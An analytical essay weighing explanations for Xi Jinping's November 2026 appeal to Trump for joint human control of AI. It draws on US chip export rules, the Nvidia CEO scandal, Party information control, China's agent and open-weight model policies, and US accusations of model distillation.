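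Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. All but Brazil are members of APEC. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes exemptions for US-headquartered companies that file monthly reports, and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

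*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips to train advanced models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). The Treasury, which Bessent heads, was therefore restricting China's computing power while he prepared to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials.

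Morrison Foerster gives 19 November, the day Xi met Trump, as the date the rule took effect, although the Associated Press reported that it applied immediately. If Xi had been offering cooperation on safety in exchange for chips, he would have had good reason that afternoon to protest or to withhold the offer. In China's account, he made the appeal without mentioning chips. He may have raised them in a part of the conversation that the account omits, and in September Ambassador Xie had combined a call for guardrails with a complaint about an AI "iron curtain". But China did not publicly make its cooperation on safety depend on chips.

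China has also been slow to buy the chips it can get. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that the United States will license for sale to Chinese companies. Lizzi Lee wrote in May that Beijing had "slow-walked" earlier purchases while officials argued over whether they would deepen China's dependence on American technology. The analysts at Fudan University put more of the blame on Washington's terms. Under American rules from January 2026, the US government takes part of the sales revenue and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and backdoors.

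Six months later the situation had hardly changed. AsiaOne reported that on 20 November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. The Fudan analysts were more optimistic, noting that Chinese-made chips had made up over 41 per cent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

The hope of easier access to chips fits China's conduct in 2024 much better than its conduct in November 2026. A government that made the appeal mainly to get chips would probably have bought more H200s. But the H200 is a second-tier chip, and Beijing may be waiting for better ones or for sales without conditions. *Deep mutual distrust* cites an estimate that China has only a seventh of America's computing power. It also quotes an adviser to the Chinese government who thought Beijing might no longer need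 to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese laboratories had released several impressive models since April.

### The Nvidia affair

The new chip rule followed a scandal at Nvidia, which designs the H200. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. According to Stan, he had admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press wrote in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) that details of the relationship were unclear.

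American policymakers were also looking into whether Alice Huang had worked for the Chinese government. Beijing called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Megaspeed said she had left in 2025 and announced an internal investigation led by outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

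In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) describes the rule of 16 November as the first policy response to the scandal. But the rule is 132 pages long, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill against remote access, so the scandal probably hastened the restrictions more than it caused them.

Xi had already made the appeal in Shanghai in July and in Washington in September, so the spying allegations do not explain it. Bessent said the allegations did not come up in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, had predicted that they would "be in the room" anyway, Stan reported.

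On 16 November, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News. If he was right, China had already gained time from good relations, and Xi would have a reason to keep the conversation about AI friendly even without asking for chips.

### Standing as a responsible power

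*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Beijing was also courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while it discussed guardrails with Washington. An appeal for human control could help with both aims by presenting China to Washington as an equal partner and to other governments as the power that takes the danger seriously while Trump refuses global rules.

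China got some favourable coverage in November, when a Euronews headline set Trump's rejection of global regulation beside Xi's call for cooperation on safety. But winning credit from other countries does not seem to have been Xi's main aim. His best chance to earn it was his speech to the APEC leaders that same morning, and he did not mention human control. The Chinese readout of his talks with Trump also omits Trump's opposition to regulation, which would have shown the contrast between the two leaders.

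The wish for equal rank with America fits the Shenzhen appeal better than the wish for wider credit. Xi addressed one leader, the American president, and asked that their two countries coordinate, which treats China as America's only peer in AI. The other APEC leaders did not need to hear him for that. Xi sought wider credit in Shanghai in July, when he was promoting a new international organisation and asked every country to keep AI under human control. China can want both kinds of standing and pursue them at different meetings.

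### Slowing a rival that is ahead

A country that is behind in AI has a reason to ask for safeguards if they slow the country in the lead. Trump has come closest to giving this explanation. In September he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). He was attacking Americans who wanted a slowdown, and he did not accuse Xi of wanting one.

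That September, Beijing had a chance to slow US AI development with American help. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi could share a Nobel peace prize for a deal on AI. Two days later Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, dismissed the American debate as "fearmongering". Before the White House summit, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both presidents had rejected a slowdown.

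Guo's response is inconclusive because Amodei's proposals would have hurt China in other ways. Amodei also wanted to stop sales of chip-making equipment to China and crack down on chip smuggling and remote access to data centres. A slowdown in both countries might also have preserved the American lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought both American supporters and opponents of a slowdown wanted to contain China.

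The evidence that China is using the appeal to hold the United States back is weak. China would gain most if only the United States slowed down, but Xi's appeal covers both countries, and he has not proposed a limit on training, computing power or the release of new models. Xie's call for "brakes" is the Chinese remark that most clearly supports this explanation, but he wanted the two countries to install them jointly.

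### The Party's authority over information

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, responds to Xi's call for "human control" by asking "whose control?" Americans mostly argue about how fast AI models should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. Lee says the main concern in China is how fast AI can spread through society without weakening the Party's control over information, data and social order.

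The best evidence for this view is Chen's September essay in a magazine linked to China's internet regulator. Chen put political security first among six categories of AI risk. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic audio, video and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake involving a senior leader might set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter supervision of data and online information, and more technology made in China. According to *Deep mutual distrust*, he did not mention AI talks with the United States.

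China's strictest AI rules are largely about political content, as you would expect from a government with these priorities. Channing Lee adds that a Chinese developer usually has more to fear from breaking the content rules than from building a model with dangerous abilities.

This explains a good deal about AI policy inside China but less about the appeal to Trump, who cannot help the Party supervise Chinese chatbots. Xi also did not ask him to act against political rumours made with American models. And the Party has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody can stop, because the Party could not control it either.

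The argument matters more for what would happen if Trump accepted the appeal. At a meeting on human control, American engineers might describe how to shut down an agent that ignores instructions, while Chinese officials might describe how companies register their algorithms and filter their chatbots' answers. Both delegations could truthfully say they had discussed control, but they might not have learned much about stopping a runaway system.

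### Agents and open-weight models

China's leaders are promoting AI agents while calling for control over them. According to SCSP, the State Council's "AI+" initiative aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. Adoption figures do not measure whether anyone is overseeing the agents. Local officials have their own incentives to build computing centres and show that people are using AI.

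China's appeal can be sincere even though it is deploying AI rapidly. An agency can use many AI agents safely if each has narrow powers, and the ban in March showed that officials will withdraw an agent they distrust. But at 90 per cent adoption, people could not approve every decision the agents made. If China's leaders mean to reach their targets, the control they want must be looser, such as supervision or an off switch.

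Open-weight models are harder to reconcile with the appeal because nobody can recall copies once they are released, but China has much to gain from releasing them. Analysts at Fudan University say developers around the world build on Chinese open models because they perform well and cost little or nothing. The software tools and cloud services that go with the models may spread too. This brings companies customers and gives the Chinese government influence in countries that cannot afford American AI or do not want to depend on it.

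Beijing promotes open-source AI development at home and abroad. A government that feared loss of control above everything else would probably keep the weights of its most capable models private, so this policy counts against the idea that fear of runaway AI drives Chinese policy as a whole. It fits better with a fear of exclusion from American models, since a country can still run open models after a foreign supplier cuts it off. Beijing may also think that the models its companies have released so far are not dangerous enough to hold back.

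The contradictions are easier to understand if we view the Chinese state as a set of institutions with different jobs. Channing Lee describes the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator as favoring control, and the planning and industry ministries as favoring speed, but acknowledges that the two camps overlap. A smaller group of officials and researchers, some of them at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on the risks of the most advanced models and seems to have much less authority.

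The security ministry could support Xi's sentence as a warning about hostile foreign powers, the researchers as backing for their tests, and the industry ministry as a principle that doesn't stop factories from installing agents. The explanations are therefore compatible, since different officials can back the same appeal for different reasons, and its vagueness probably makes this easier. *Deep mutual distrust* reports that Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI, one of the committees it uses to centralise decisions. Such a group would have to choose between these priorities when they conflict.

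### Theft accusations and the case for talking anyway

Many American officials doubt that they can work with China on AI safety, whatever its motives. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of using distillation, or training on another model's outputs, to extract the abilities of American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale of the campaigns and to how the companies got around American restrictions on access, which they say happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

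Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, rejected the charges the next day as unfounded and politically motivated. Liu called the American complaint a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry instead defended distillation as normal in the industry, an argument that, unlike Liu's, does not depend on the accusation being false. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if the United States penalised Chinese laboratories.

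Bessent alleged on 20 November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but AsiaOne quotes no example or evidence from him. If he is right, China's own models are part of the danger that Xi wants the two countries to guard against. Neither accusation shows that the appeal is insincere, because a government can tolerate copying by its companies and still fear what the copied models might do. But the accusations make it harder for American officials to trust what China tells them about its models.

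Singer argued in May that a dangerous model could cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever country built it, and that neither government could contain the worst misuse alone. This case for talks does not depend on the two sides trusting each other. He proposed limiting the talks to extreme risks and starting with how to test for them. The two sides might compare how they organise "red teams", groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts they use to draw out sensitive information or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Bessent's plan in November to compare checks on models before launch was similar.

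Sceptics respond mostly with doubts about who would attend the talks. In *Deep mutual distrust*, Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, says that China's "scripted" diplomacy did not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. Other American veterans of that dialogue wanted Chinese participants with the authority to negotiate instead of officials repeating prepared points. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so the Americans struggle to work out whom to deal with. Informal talks between academics and retired officials could fill some of the gap, but American officials allege that China sends spies to such meetings.

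Singer agrees that the 2024 talks failed, but he thinks China has since begun to take extreme risks more seriously. This addresses the complaint that the two sides were discussing different subjects. It does not address Center's complaint, because a Chinese expert may understand the risks and still not be allowed to depart from a script.

Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, was also doubtful before the White House summit in September. He expected little more than a statement of principles and thought that agreeing on concrete joint steps might take "some accident or crisis". Within a week the two governments had agreed to create the incident channel, which was more than he had expected, at least on paper.
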